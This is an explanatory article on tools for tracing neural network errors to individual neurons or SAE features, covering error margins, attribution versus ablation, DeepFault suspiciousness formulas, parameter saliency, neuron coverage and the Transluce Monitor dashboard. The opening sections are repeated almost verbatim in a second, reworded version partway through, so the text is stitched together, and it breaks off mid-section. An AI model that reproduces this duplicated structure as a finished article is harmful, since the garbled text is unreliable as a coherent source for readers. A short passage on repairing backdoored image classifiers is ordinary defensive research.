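# Automated tools for finding neuron-level errors in neural networks, and how they are validated

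## Model errors, neurons and features, and what a tool has to show

Neuron-level error analysis is the attempt to trace a neural network's wrong answer to the few internal elements that produced it. For example, an image classifier may label a husky a wolf, or a language model may output that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Researchers can inspect every number the network computed to produce the answer, but there are far too many to read. They have therefore built tools that rank the elements, group them, describe them, or alter them and record how the answer changes. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computation. Engineers who know where a fault is could repair or monitor it without retraining the whole model.

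### Neurons and features

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one position in such a list. It takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The best-known such function, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result is the neuron's activation. In an image classifier, a neuron has one activation per image (or per patch of the image). A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron has one activation per token.

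Most current language models are transformers. Their layers contain an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The MLP expands its input into a longer list, applies the nonlinearity and shrinks the result again. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both take neurons from the longer list, just before the shrinking step. The nonlinearity acts on each entry of that list separately, so a single entry is more likely to mean something by itself there than after the shrinking step, which mixes the entries together.

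A neuron often responds to several completely distinct concepts, a property that researchers call polysemanticity (Foote, 2024, *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*). The favoured explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

Suppose a network has four neurons, which form six different pairs, and it represents each of six concepts by activating one pair. Each neuron then helps represent three concepts. Later layers can tell the concepts apart if only one is present at a time, but two together can be ambiguous, because activating neurons 1 and 2 plus neurons 3 and 4 produces the same pattern as activating neurons 1 and 3 plus neurons 2 and 4. This sharing also makes errors harder to trace. Neuron 1 may be active on a wrong answer because of any of its three concepts, and switching it off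 disturbs all three.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the mixing. An SAE is a small extra network that an analyst trains on the activations of one layer of the original model. Call those activations x. The SAE first computes

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

where W_enc is a learned matrix, the two b's are learned offsets and g is a nonlinearity, traditionally ReLU. The list f is longer than x, eight times as long in the SAEs that Arora and colleagues set beside neurons. A second learned matrix then rebuilds an approximation of x from f. Training penalises two things at once: the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, and the total size of the entries in f. The second penalty pushes most entries to zero on any given input, so the SAE has to describe x with a handful of active entries out of many. Each entry goes with one direction in the layer's activations,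 and that direction is a feature. The hope is that a feature stands for one concept even where no neuron does.

Features can themselves be polysemantic, and because the reconstruction is never perfect, they leave out some of what the layer carries. They are also part of a second, separately trained network rather than the model under study. Arora and colleagues dispute the common belief that neurons are a worse place to look than features. Since tools exist for both, "unit" will mean a single neuron or a single feature, depending on the tool.

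### Errors and the error margin

Here, an error is a disagreement between the model's choice and the label marked as correct. If that label is wrong, a tool may search for the cause of a mistake that the network never made.

Right or wrong is a coarse measurement, and an intervention can weaken an error a good deal without removing it. So analysts work with the scores behind the choice. Before a model picks an answer it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. The error margin is the score of the wrong answer minus the score of the right one:

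m = score(wrong) − score(right).

A positive margin means the model prefers the wrong answer, and a correction has to bring it below zero. The size has a concrete meaning too. With the usual conversion of logits to probabilities, the wrong answer is e^m times as probable as the right one, so a margin of 2 makes it about 7.4 times as probable and a margin of 1 about 2.7 times. (Many papers subtract in the other order. Yavuz and Arora and colleagues both take right minus wrong, and a reader has to flip the sign to compare.)

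The margin compares only two candidate answers. An intervention can shrink it without fixing the error, either by giving a third, equally wrong answer the highest score or by damaging the model so badly that all the scores converge. When an answer spans several tokens, the margin usually covers only the first. It therefore helps to read the model's output after an intervention as well as measure the margin.

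### One unit, measured five ways

Suppose a unit has activation h, and on some input that the model gets wrong the error margin depends on h as follows:

m(h) = h + max(0, 1 − h).

The first term is the unit's own contribution toward the wrong answer. The second represents a backup path through the network, which adds nothing while h is above 1 and contributes toward the same wrong answer once h drops below 1. On this input h = 2, so the margin is 2 + 0 = 2 and the model errs.

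Activation is the simplest of the five measurements, and here it is 2. If the same unit is near zero whenever the model answers correctly, the difference is a reason to look at the unit more closely, but it does not show whether the unit contributes to the answer.

Attribution estimates the contribution without changing the model. The usual method multiplies the activation h by the gradient of the margin with respect to h. At h = 2 the gradient is 1, so the attribution is 2 × 1 = 2. As a prediction, this means that setting h to zero would lower the margin by 2 and leave the two answers tied.

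Attribution takes much less computation than direct testing. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, gives the slope for every unit at once, whereas a direct test needs a fresh run of the model for each unit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions in a 70-billion-parameter model reading a 1,024-token prompt. Running the model that many times to explain one answer is impractical, so they propose screening with the attribution estimate and then testing the highest-ranked positions directly.

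Ablation tests the unit's effect directly by replacing its activation, here with zero, and running the rest of the network again. The margin falls by 1, to m(0) = 0 + 1 = 1, and the model still gives the wrong answer. Attribution predicted a fall of 2, but the backup path made up the difference. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

The estimate missed this because it uses the slope of the margin at h = 2, where the backup term is flat at zero. That slope doesn't show that the term switches on at lower values of h. Kramár and colleagues describe this problem, in which the function is flat where the analyst measures it but bends before reaching the replacement value. It can hide a unit's importance as easily as exaggerate it. They also describe a second problem, in which a unit affects the answer both directly and through later layers, in opposite directions.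 When the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can make a sizeable net effect look close to zero.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, define the gap as the true change minus the estimated one, which in the example is −1 − (−2) = 1. They attribute most such gaps to how the network downstream of the unit responds, and the invented backup is in that part of the network. Their remedy adds a term for the curvature of the margin, but m(h) is straight around h = 2, so a single correction computed there would be zero.

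A method called integrated gradients does better on this unit because it averages the slope over the whole path from the replacement value to the actual one. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 0 for half the path and 1 for the other half, so the average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1 matches the ablation result. The method needs a backward pass for every point at which the analyst samples the slope.

I would not conclude that attribution is simply wrong, though.

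## Model errors, neurons and features, and what a tool has to show

Neuron-level error analysis is the attempt to trace a neural network's wrong answer to the few internal elements that produced it. For example, an image classifier labels a husky a wolf, or a language model answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Researchers can inspect every number the network computed to reach that answer, but there are far too many to read through, so they have built tools that rank the elements, group them, describe them, or alter them and record how the answer changes. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computation. If it succeeds, engineers who know where a fault is could repair or monitor it without retraining the whole model.

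### Neurons and features

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one position in such a list. It takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, whose output is the neuron's activation. The best-known such function, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has a separate activation at every token.

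Most current language models are transformers. Their layers contain an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The MLP expands its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinearity, and shrinks the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both take neurons from the longer list, just before the shrinking step. Because the nonlinearity acts on each entry of that list separately, a single entry has a better chance of being interpretable on its own there than after the shrinking step, which mixes the entries together.

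A neuron often has several functions. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) describes neurons that respond to several distinct concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The favoured explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

Suppose, for example, that a network has four neurons, which form six different pairs, and that it represents each of six concepts by switching on one pair. Each neuron then takes part in three concepts. Later layers can still tell the concepts apart if only one is present at a time. Two concepts together can be ambiguous, because neurons 1 and 2 plus neurons 3 and 4 look exactly like neurons 1 and 3 plus neurons 2 and 4. Sharing neurons also makes errors harder to trace. Neuron 1 may be active on a wrong answer because of any of its three concepts,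 and switching it off disturbs all three.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the mixing. An SAE is a small extra network that an analyst trains on the activations of one layer of the original model. Call those activations x. The SAE first computes

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

where W_enc is a learned matrix, the two b's are learned offsets and g is a nonlinearity, traditionally ReLU. The list f is longer than x, eight times as long in the SAEs that Arora and colleagues set beside neurons. A second learned matrix then rebuilds an approximation of x from f. Training typically penalises two things at once: the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, and the total size of the entries in f. The second penalty pushes most entries to zero on any given input, so the SAE has to describe x with a handful of active entries out of many. Each entry goes with one direction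 in the layer's activations, and that direction is a feature. The hope is that a feature stands for one concept even where no neuron does.

Features can be polysemantic too, and because the reconstruction is imperfect, they miss some of the information the layer carries. They also belong to a second, separately trained network, whereas neurons belong to the model under study. Arora and colleagues dispute the common belief that neurons are a worse place to look than features. Some tools work on neurons and others on features, and "unit" here means a single neuron or feature, depending on the tool.

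### Errors and the error margin

These tools define an error as a difference between the model's choice and the label marked as correct. If that label is wrong, a tool may search for the cause of a mistake the network never made.

Right or wrong is a coarse measurement, and an intervention can weaken an error a good deal without removing it. So analysts work with the scores behind the choice. Before a model picks an answer it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. The error margin is the score of the wrong answer minus the score of the right one:

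m = score(wrong) − score(right).

A positive margin means the model prefers the wrong answer, and a correction has to bring it below zero. The size has a concrete meaning too. With the usual conversion of logits to probabilities, the wrong answer is e^m times as probable as the right one, so a margin of 2 makes it about 7.4 times as probable and a margin of 1 about 2.7 times. (Some papers subtract in the other order. Yavuz and Arora and colleagues both take right minus wrong, and a reader has to flip the sign to compare.)

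The margin compares only two candidate answers. An intervention can shrink it while a third, equally wrong answer becomes the top choice, or while the model stops working properly in general. When an answer spans several tokens, the margin often covers only the first. It therefore helps to read the model's output after an intervention as well as checking the margin.

### One unit, measured five ways

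Suppose a unit has activation h, and on some input that the model gets wrong the error margin depends on h as follows:

m(h) = h + max(0, 1 − h).

The first term is the unit's own push toward the wrong answer. The second represents a backup path through the network, which adds nothing while h is above 1 and pushes toward the same wrong answer once h drops below 1. On this input h = 2, so the margin is 2 + 0 = 2 and the model errs.

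Activation is the simplest of the five measurements, and in this example it is 2. If the same unit's activation is near zero whenever the model answers correctly, the unit is worth examining more closely, but this difference does not establish whether the unit contributes to the answer.

Attribution estimates the contribution without intervening on the model. The usual method multiplies the activation by the gradient, which here is the slope of the margin with respect to h. At h = 2 the slope is 1, so the attribution is 2 × 1 = 2. This predicts that setting h to zero would lower the margin by 2 and leave the two answers tied.

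Attribution is attractive because it takes little compute. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, yields the slope for every unit at once, whereas a direct test needs a fresh run of the model for each unit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions in a 70-billion-parameter model processing a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Running the model once for each position to explain a single answer would be impractical, so they propose screening with the attribution estimate and then testing the highest-ranked candidates directly.

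The direct test is ablation, which replaces the unit's activation, here with zero, and runs the rest of the network again. The margin is now m(0) = 0 + 1 = 1. It has fallen by 1, half of the forecast, because the backup path offset the rest, and the model still gives the wrong answer. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

The estimate missed this because it uses the slope of the margin near h = 2, where the backup term is flat at zero. The slope there doesn't show that the term will switch on at lower values of h. Kramár and colleagues describe this problem, in which a function is flat where the analyst measures it but bends somewhere on the way to the replacement value. In their cases it hides important units, but here it exaggerates the effect of one. They also describe how a unit may affect the answer both directly and through later layers, in opposite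 directions. When the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can make a sizeable net effect look close to zero.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate the gap as the true change minus the estimated one, which in the example is −1 − (−2) = 1. They trace most of such gaps to the network's response downstream of the unit, which is where the example's hypothetical backup sits. They correct for this by adding a term for the curvature of the margin, but m(h) is straight around h = 2, so a single correction computed there would be zero.

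Integrated gradients is more accurate for this unit because it averages the slope over the path from the replacement value to the actual one. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 0 for half the path and 1 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. This gives an estimate of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as the ablation. The method requires a backward pass for every point at which the analyst samples the slope.

The attribution of 2 correctly measures how much of the present margin comes from this unit while the rest of the network stays as it is. If the analyst holds the backup at zero and then ablates the unit, the margin does fall by 2. But someone who wants to repair the model needs to know how much the margin changes when the backup can react, as it can in a working model.

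The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the original activation. Yavuz distinguishes four choices: zero, the unit's average over other prompts, its value on a different prompt, and its value on a prompt the analyst picked for the purpose. Suppose h is close to 2 on nearly every input, whether the model errs or not. Replacing it with its average then changes almost nothing, while replacing it with zero still lowers the margin by 1. The answer depends on the constant this unit supplies, but there is no sign that the unit carries information specific to this question. The rest of the network may also rarely receive a zero from this unit in normal use, so part of the effect could be a reaction to an unusual input.

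Steering raises or lowers the activation while the model runs, by adding to it or multiplying it. With a multiplier α, the activation h becomes αh. Setting α = 1 leaves it unchanged, α = 0 is zero ablation, and α = 1.5 strengthens it by 50%. Studies define strength differently, so a strength of 3 in one paper may not be equivalent to a strength of 3 in another. A sweep repeats the intervention over a range of strengths and records the margin at each.

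| Multiplier α | Activation αh | Actual margin | Margin forecast from the slope at h = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The margin stays at 1 for every h from 1 down, including negative values, because the backup grows exactly as fast as h falls. So no setting of this unit corrects the error, and weakening it past α = 0.5 has no further effect. The analyst could not have found where the effect stops from a single ablation.

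On the flat stretch, attribution and ablation can both miss a unit's contribution. Suppose h is 0.5 on a second input. The margin is 1, and the unit supplies half of it. Attribution gives zero because the slope is zero, and ablation gives zero because the backup replaces whatever the unit loses. Yet raising h to 2 would double the margin. A null result from ablation can therefore mean either that a unit has no part in the error or that another component can compensate for its loss.

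### What a validation can ask

Unlike an invented formula, a real network doesn't come with a known answer to check a tool against. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, therefore proposes testing tools on models with planted defects, where the tester knows the cause beforehand. For ordinary errors, the evidence has to come from separate checks. These should support a localisation claim, which is the claim that these particular units, and not many interchangeable ones, carry the error. Someone checking such a claim can ask the following questions.

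1. Does the unit's activity go with the error? It should differ between wrong answers and right ones, though Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that observation alone shows only what a unit encodes, which the model may or may not use.
2. Does changing the unit change the error? Ablation and steering test this, and a drop in the margin is a weaker result than a corrected answer.
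3. Does a matched random control do the same? The control applies the same intervention to equally many randomly chosen units from the same layers, and if the margin moves as far, the chosen units have nothing special about them.
4. Does the search find the same unit again on new data? The best few out of many thousands will include some that stand out by luck, so the test needs examples that played no part in the choice.
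5. Could other units have been picked equally well? *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) argues that many incompatible explanations of one behaviour can meet the same strict criteria, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) keeps this apart from the Hydra effect, in which the network compensates after an intervention.
6. What else breaks? A polysemantic unit takes its other jobs with it when it goes, so Barez proposes scanning general abilities after a repair and checking whether the old fault has returned in another form.
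7. Does the explanation reproduce the model's actual mistakes? If a model errs on 50 of 1,000 questions and an explanation matches all 950 right answers but only 20 of the wrong ones, it agrees with the model 97% of the time, while its error agreement, the share of wrong answers it reproduces exactly, is 40%.

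## Ranking neurons by how their activity differs on errors

A neuron that is active when the model is wrong and inactive when the model is right may be contributing to the errors. This evidence is the easiest to collect, because an analyst only has to run the model on labelled examples and record activations, without intervening on the network. Some early neuron rankings copied formulas that software engineers already had for the same kind of evidence about lines of code.

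### Counting failures and passes

In spectrum-based fault localisation, an engineer runs a set of tests on a program and counts, for each line of code, how many failing tests and how many passing tests ran it. Lines that run mostly in failing tests rank highest for inspection. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied this method to neural networks. A neuron counts as active on an input if its activation exceeds a preset threshold, and a test fails if the network misclassifies the input.

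Let F be the number of failures and P the number of passes, and let a neuron be active on f of the failures and p of the passes. Eniser and colleagues tried three suspiciousness formulas:

Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

D* = f³ / (p + F − f)

The exponent in D* is adjustable, and they used 3. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 test inputs and passes on 900. Four invented neurons would score as follows.

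| Neuron | Active on failures | Active on passes | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 120 | 0.857 | 0.566 | 3,657 |
| B | 100 | 900 | 0.5 | 0.316 | 1,111 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.224 | 1.3 |
| D | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three formulas rank A above B, whose activity doesn't help identify errors because it is active on every input. They rank C differently. Tarantula compares how often a neuron is active on failures and on passes, so C gets a perfect score because it is never active on a pass, even though it is active on only 5 of the 100 failures. Ochiai is the geometric mean of the share of failures that activate the neuron and the share of inputs activating it that are failures. For A these are 80% and 40%, which gives √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.566. Every input that activates C is a failure, but these inputs make up only 5% of all failures, so Ochiai ranks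 C below even B. D* gives still more weight to covering many failures because it cubes f.

Tarantula's preference for rarely active neurons is risky in a large network. If a neuron is active on two of the 1,000 inputs, chosen at random, there is about a 1% chance that both are failures. Among 10,000 such neurons, about 100 would score a perfect 1 by chance. Ochiai scores depend on the error rate. An always-active neuron scores 0.316 when 10% of inputs fail but only 0.2 when 4% do, so an analyst can't compare scores between models of different accuracy.

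Every formula gives neuron D a score of zero, even though it is inactive on every error and active on every correct answer. It might detect something the model needs for the right answer, so its failure to activate could be the sole cause of the errors. The analogy with code is weakest here, because a neuron below the threshold still passes a number to the next layer, whereas a line of code that did not run has no effect.

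### DeepFault's test with altered images

Eniser and colleagues ranked neurons in six image classifiers. Three had 150 or 160 hidden neurons each and classified handwritten digits from MNIST with accuracies of 95% to 96.6%. The other three sorted small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes with accuracies of 70.1% to 76.1%.

To validate a ranking, they took images that the network classified correctly and altered the pixels to make the top-ranked neurons more active. They used gradient ascent, which changes each pixel in the direction that raises the neurons' average activation, and limited each pixel's change to 10% of its range. They reasoned that if the neurons were badly trained, making them more active would spread bad information through the network and cause new mistakes. As a control, they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen neurons that were distributed across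 the layers in a similar way to the top-ranked ones.

In the MNIST network with five layers of 30 neurons, accuracy fell to 20% on images altered to excite ten neurons chosen by Ochiai, compared with 75% for ten random neurons. In the CIFAR-10 network with four layers of 128 neurons, the figures were 16% and 79%. Altering images to excite the neurons chosen by D* left accuracy at 90% on that network, so it did less damage than exciting random neurons. Across all six networks, Tarantula and Ochiai differed significantly from random choice, while D* did so only on MNIST.

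This effect is real and the control is sensible, but the result is weaker evidence about errors than it appears. Eniser and colleagues altered the image, not the neuron, and altering an image changes the activity of many neurons at once. They found that images built to excite the few most suspicious neurons often excited the next most suspicious ones too. They also found that altered images were more likely to fool the network when the chosen neurons were in deeper layers, and on one CIFAR-10 network D* picked mostly neurons in early layers, unlike Tarantula. They report one random baseline for all three formulas, which can't match each formula's choice of layers when those choices differ.

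The larger problem is that turning up a neuron can cause mistakes even if that neuron didn't cause the mistakes that made it suspicious. The scores were computed separately for each class. Suppose the network mistakes some images of a 3 for an 8. The neurons most active on those failures may well be good detectors of an 8. Turning them up on a clean 3 will then produce an 8, as it should, but this will be counted as proof of a defect. A more direct test would turn the suspicious neurons down on the original failures and count how many answers became right.

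The choice of formula also affects which neurons are flagged. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares the neurons that Tarantula, Ochiai and a third formula, Barinel, flag in the same networks. Ochiai and Barinel often picked the same neurons, but Tarantula picked a distinct set, particularly in convolutional networks. The paper treats this as a reason to combine methods. The disagreement is also a reason to doubt any single list, since three summaries of the same counts should flag the same neurons if the fault has one clear location.

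### Parameter saliency

Activity counts ignore what happens to a neuron's output afterwards. If a neuron responds to the right thing but the weight that carries its signal onward is wrong, its activation looks normal on every input. In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022) ranked the weights themselves, using the gradient of the loss (the penalty that training is meant to reduce). The saliency of a parameter θ on an image is |∂L/∂θ|, or how fast the loss L changes as θ changes.

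They averaged these values within each convolutional filter, a small set of weights that the network slides across an image to detect one pattern. They then standardised each filter's score by subtracting its mean over a validation set and dividing by its standard deviation, because filters in early layers have large gradients on almost every image. For example, a raw saliency of 0.32 becomes a standardised score of 0.4 for a filter with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while a raw saliency of 0.06 becomes a score of 4 for a filter with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The ranking therefore picks out filters that matter much more than usual for the image being examined.

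Levin and colleagues found higher average saliency on misclassified images and took this as evidence that salient filters are malfunctioning. But the result is close to automatic. With the usual classification loss, the gradient at the correct class's output is the probability the model gave that class minus 1. The gradient therefore has size 0.05 if the model gave the correct class 95%, and 0.96 if it gave 4%. Gradients in earlier layers are computed from those at the output, so errors tend to raise saliency throughout the network.

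Their interventions are better evidence. They switched off the most salient filters of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on every ImageNet validation image that it misclassified. Removing the top 100 lowered the model's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, against about 7% for 100 random filters. So the ranking found filters that supported the wrong answers, but removing them corrected at most 12% of the errors. That share peaked with around 30 filters off, then declined as removing more filters damaged the network.

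In their main test, Levin and colleagues tried to correct a misclassified image by taking a single training step on it and updating only a small number of filters. They repeated this separately for more than 10,000 images. Updating the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these images as updating the entire network. This is unsurprising, because they chose the filters for their large gradients, and a training step lowers the loss fastest along large gradients.

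The more informative result comes from images not used in the training step. Each repaired image was matched with the ten misclassified images in a separately collected test set that had the most similar saliency profiles. Updating the salient filters corrected more of these neighbours than updating random or least salient filters did. The neighbours tended to be confused in similar ways rather than to look alike. For instance, beagles mistaken for basset hounds were grouped with basset hounds mistaken for beagles, in photographs that hid the dogs' legs or showed them from above.

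This is evidence that some errors share a mechanism that can be changed through a few filters. It doesn't establish that the repair is safe, because the search covered only images the model already got wrong, so breaking correct answers would not have lowered the score. An average over neighbours also doesn't show whether the model learned to tell beagles from basset hounds or just became more likely to answer "beagle", which would correct some mislabelled beagles but cause more basset hounds to be labelled as beagles.

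Levin and colleagues also traced salient filters back to pixels. For one photograph of a great white shark, ResNet-50 gave "killer whale" a probability of 78% and the shark 4%. The pixels that drove the ten most salient filters lay on a seal and a boat. Covering the seal alone left the answer wrong, but covering both raised the shark to 44% and lowered "killer whale" to 24%. When they pasted the seal and boat into 40 other shark photographs, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39, by an average of 3.75%. The seal and boat therefore had much less influence in those photographs than in the original.

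### Neuron coverage, a score that failed

Neuron coverage is an older idea than suspiciousness, and it measures the test set rather than individual neurons. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. A test can't reveal a bug in a line it never reaches. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs pushes above a threshold. The full MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which seemed to leave plenty of behaviour untested. Several test generators were then designed to create inputs that would increase coverage.

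*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) soon raised doubts. It argues that these generators found mistakes because they searched for adversarial inputs, meaning inputs altered on purpose to fool a model, and that high coverage had little to do with it. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues then tested the measure on a larger scale in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took two standard methods for making adversarial inputs and added a term that rewards spreading activity evenly over a layer, which raises coverage. Using eight networks and many settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each.

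They asked whether test sets with higher coverage were better. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the rate at which the inputs fooled the model, one for each combination of network, attack method and activation threshold. Only 2 were strongly positive (0.7 or more), and 33 were negative. Both strong correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from one network under one attack. Under the other attack, the same network had correlations of −0.16 and −0.10 at the same thresholds.

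Part of the negative trend may come from how Harel-Canada and colleagues raised coverage. The extra term they used interferes with the attack's changes to the pixels, and the average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. They therefore also examined test sets from the original DeepXplore software and from a second generator called DeepTest. Neither tool's tests showed a strong positive link between coverage and errors found. Some of the images that these tools made from driving scenes were completely white but still had the original steering angle as their correct answer.

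They also altered 300 correctly classified images, 30 of each digit, using a generator whose only goal was to raise coverage. Afterwards, their MNIST network labelled 45% of the images as an 8. Images of an 8 activate more neurons in this network than images of other digits, and the generator had raised coverage by making images look like an 8.

Coverage is based on the assumption that each neuron detects its own feature, so an inactive neuron means an untested feature. This assumption fails because some neurons are polysemantic and because neurons work in combination. A network with n neurons has 2^n possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, but inputs that activate nearly all the neurons at once can produce a high coverage score. For example, one picture of a car and a stop sign would cover a driving model's neurons for both without testing the model on either alone.

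Harel-Canada and colleagues call coverage a poor target for generating tests, but they don't call it useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a related finding that retraining models on coverage-guided inputs raised coverage without a matching improvement in model quality. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) continues work on the measure by distinguishing coverage of a neuron's main range of activity from coverage of its extremes, and by adding coverage measures for whole layers.

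### Fault localisation in 2025 and 2026

Much of what software engineers now call fault localisation for neural networks looks for mistakes in the training program rather than in individual neurons. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) monitored the values passing between layers during training and identified the faulty layer or setting in 21 of 40 buggy models. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared later tools of this kind on faults such as a wrong learning rate, an unsuitable loss function or a missing layer. The comparison doesn't rank DeepFault or parameter saliency, but it reveals a problem with scoring any such tool.

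The best average recall, the share of true faults that a tool named, was 0.31. Kim and colleagues then searched for alternative repairs that improved the model as much as the official one, or more, and accepted those as correct too. The best recall rose to 0.61. About half of the apparent success therefore depended on how many right answers the benchmark recognised. Someone who plants a fault in one neuron and scores a tool on finding exactly that neuron could meet the same difficulty, because changes elsewhere may repair the model equally well. (GPT-4, which received the faulty program as text, reached 0.91, though Kim and colleagues had to match its free-form answers to fault types by hand.)

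Recent work has moved from measuring how active neurons are toward measuring how much they contribute to an error. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate neurons that cause the error from those that are merely active. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each member of a team with its average contribution over all the teams it could join. Exact values would take far too much computation, so the method approximates them in one backward pass.

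Their main example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants through the training data so that any image containing it gets the attacker's chosen label. They process the same triggered image with a faulty model and a clean one, and score neuron j by

C(j) = |S_faulty(j) − S_clean(j)|,

where S(j) is the neuron's estimated contribution to the output in question. They rank whole layers by the average of this difference, then rank neurons within the worst layers. An always-active neuron like B scores zero if it contributes equally in both models, however active it is.

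Sun and colleagues pass the selected neurons to an optimiser that adjusts their weights. On a score that combines repair with preserved accuracy, they report gains over the best rival methods of up to 10.56% for backdoors, 5.78% for adversarial inputs and 11.82% for unfair treatment of groups, with accuracy typically falling by less than 2%. These figures reflect the combined effect of the ranking and the optimiser. Running the same optimiser on a matched set of randomly chosen neurons would isolate the effect of the ranking.

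The backdoor comparison also needs a clean copy of the model, which is available if someone kept the version from before the attack. For an ordinary mistake, there is usually no copy without the mistake. Retraining the model from scratch would not solve this, because neuron 17 in the new model may have nothing in common with neuron 17 in the original.

### Difficult inputs and late neurons

Similar tools exist for language models. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) presents several methods that rank neurons by how well they track a labelled property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun. A user could label errors instead. Sparse probes for hallucination take this approach, while a simpler method, the differential activation score, compares a neuron's activity on two sets of prompts. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that most of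 their methods rely on correlation between neurons and the input. The toolkit's ablation function removes neurons only from the trained classifier that reads the activations, so it can show that the classifier needs a neuron but not whether the language model does.

Neuron A from the table shows how a neuron can correlate strongly with errors without being faulty. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 test images are blurred, and that the model fails on 80 of them but on only 20 of the 800 sharp ones. If A detects blur perfectly, it is active on exactly those 200 images. Its Tarantula score is then 0.857, because the model fails more often on blurred images.

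An analyst who suspects this can recompute the score on blurred images alone. A is active on all 80 failures and all 120 passes in that subset, so its Tarantula score drops to 0.5, the same as that of the always-active neuron B. This check rules out many false leads with little effort and needs no intervention, but it works only for sources of difficulty that the analyst has thought of and can label.

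A neuron near the output may also be active on errors because it passes along a wrong answer already computed in earlier layers. Most of the suspicious neurons in DeepFault's MNIST networks were in the deeper layers, where such neurons would be. Switching one off might correct the output even though the error began in an earlier layer. To find where it began, an analyst has to change earlier activations and trace the effect forward.

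## How an error dashboard is built and how far its labels can be trusted

A ranking identifies neurons only by number, such as "layer 31, neuron 8,883", without describing what they respond to. An analyst can find out by reading text on which a neuron was active, but that takes a few minutes per neuron. Dashboards attach a machine-written label to every neuron in advance, so the analyst can scan the list for anything out of place. The analyst's explanation of the error then depends on the labels as much as on the ranking.

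### From a prompt to 500 switched-off neurons

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, released a dashboard called Monitor in October 2024. It works on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and the two extremes can occur on different kinds of text. One neuron is most negative on text about places such as Portland and Puget Sound, and most positive on text with phrases such as "east coast". Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore produced two labels per neuron in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, one for each sign, or about 917,000 labels.

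After the model answers a user's prompt, Monitor sorts the neurons by normalised activation or by attribution. Sorting by normalised activation puts unusually active neurons first, and the normalisation keeps neurons with naturally large outputs from filling the top of the list. Sorting by attribution ranks neurons by their estimated contribution to a chosen output.

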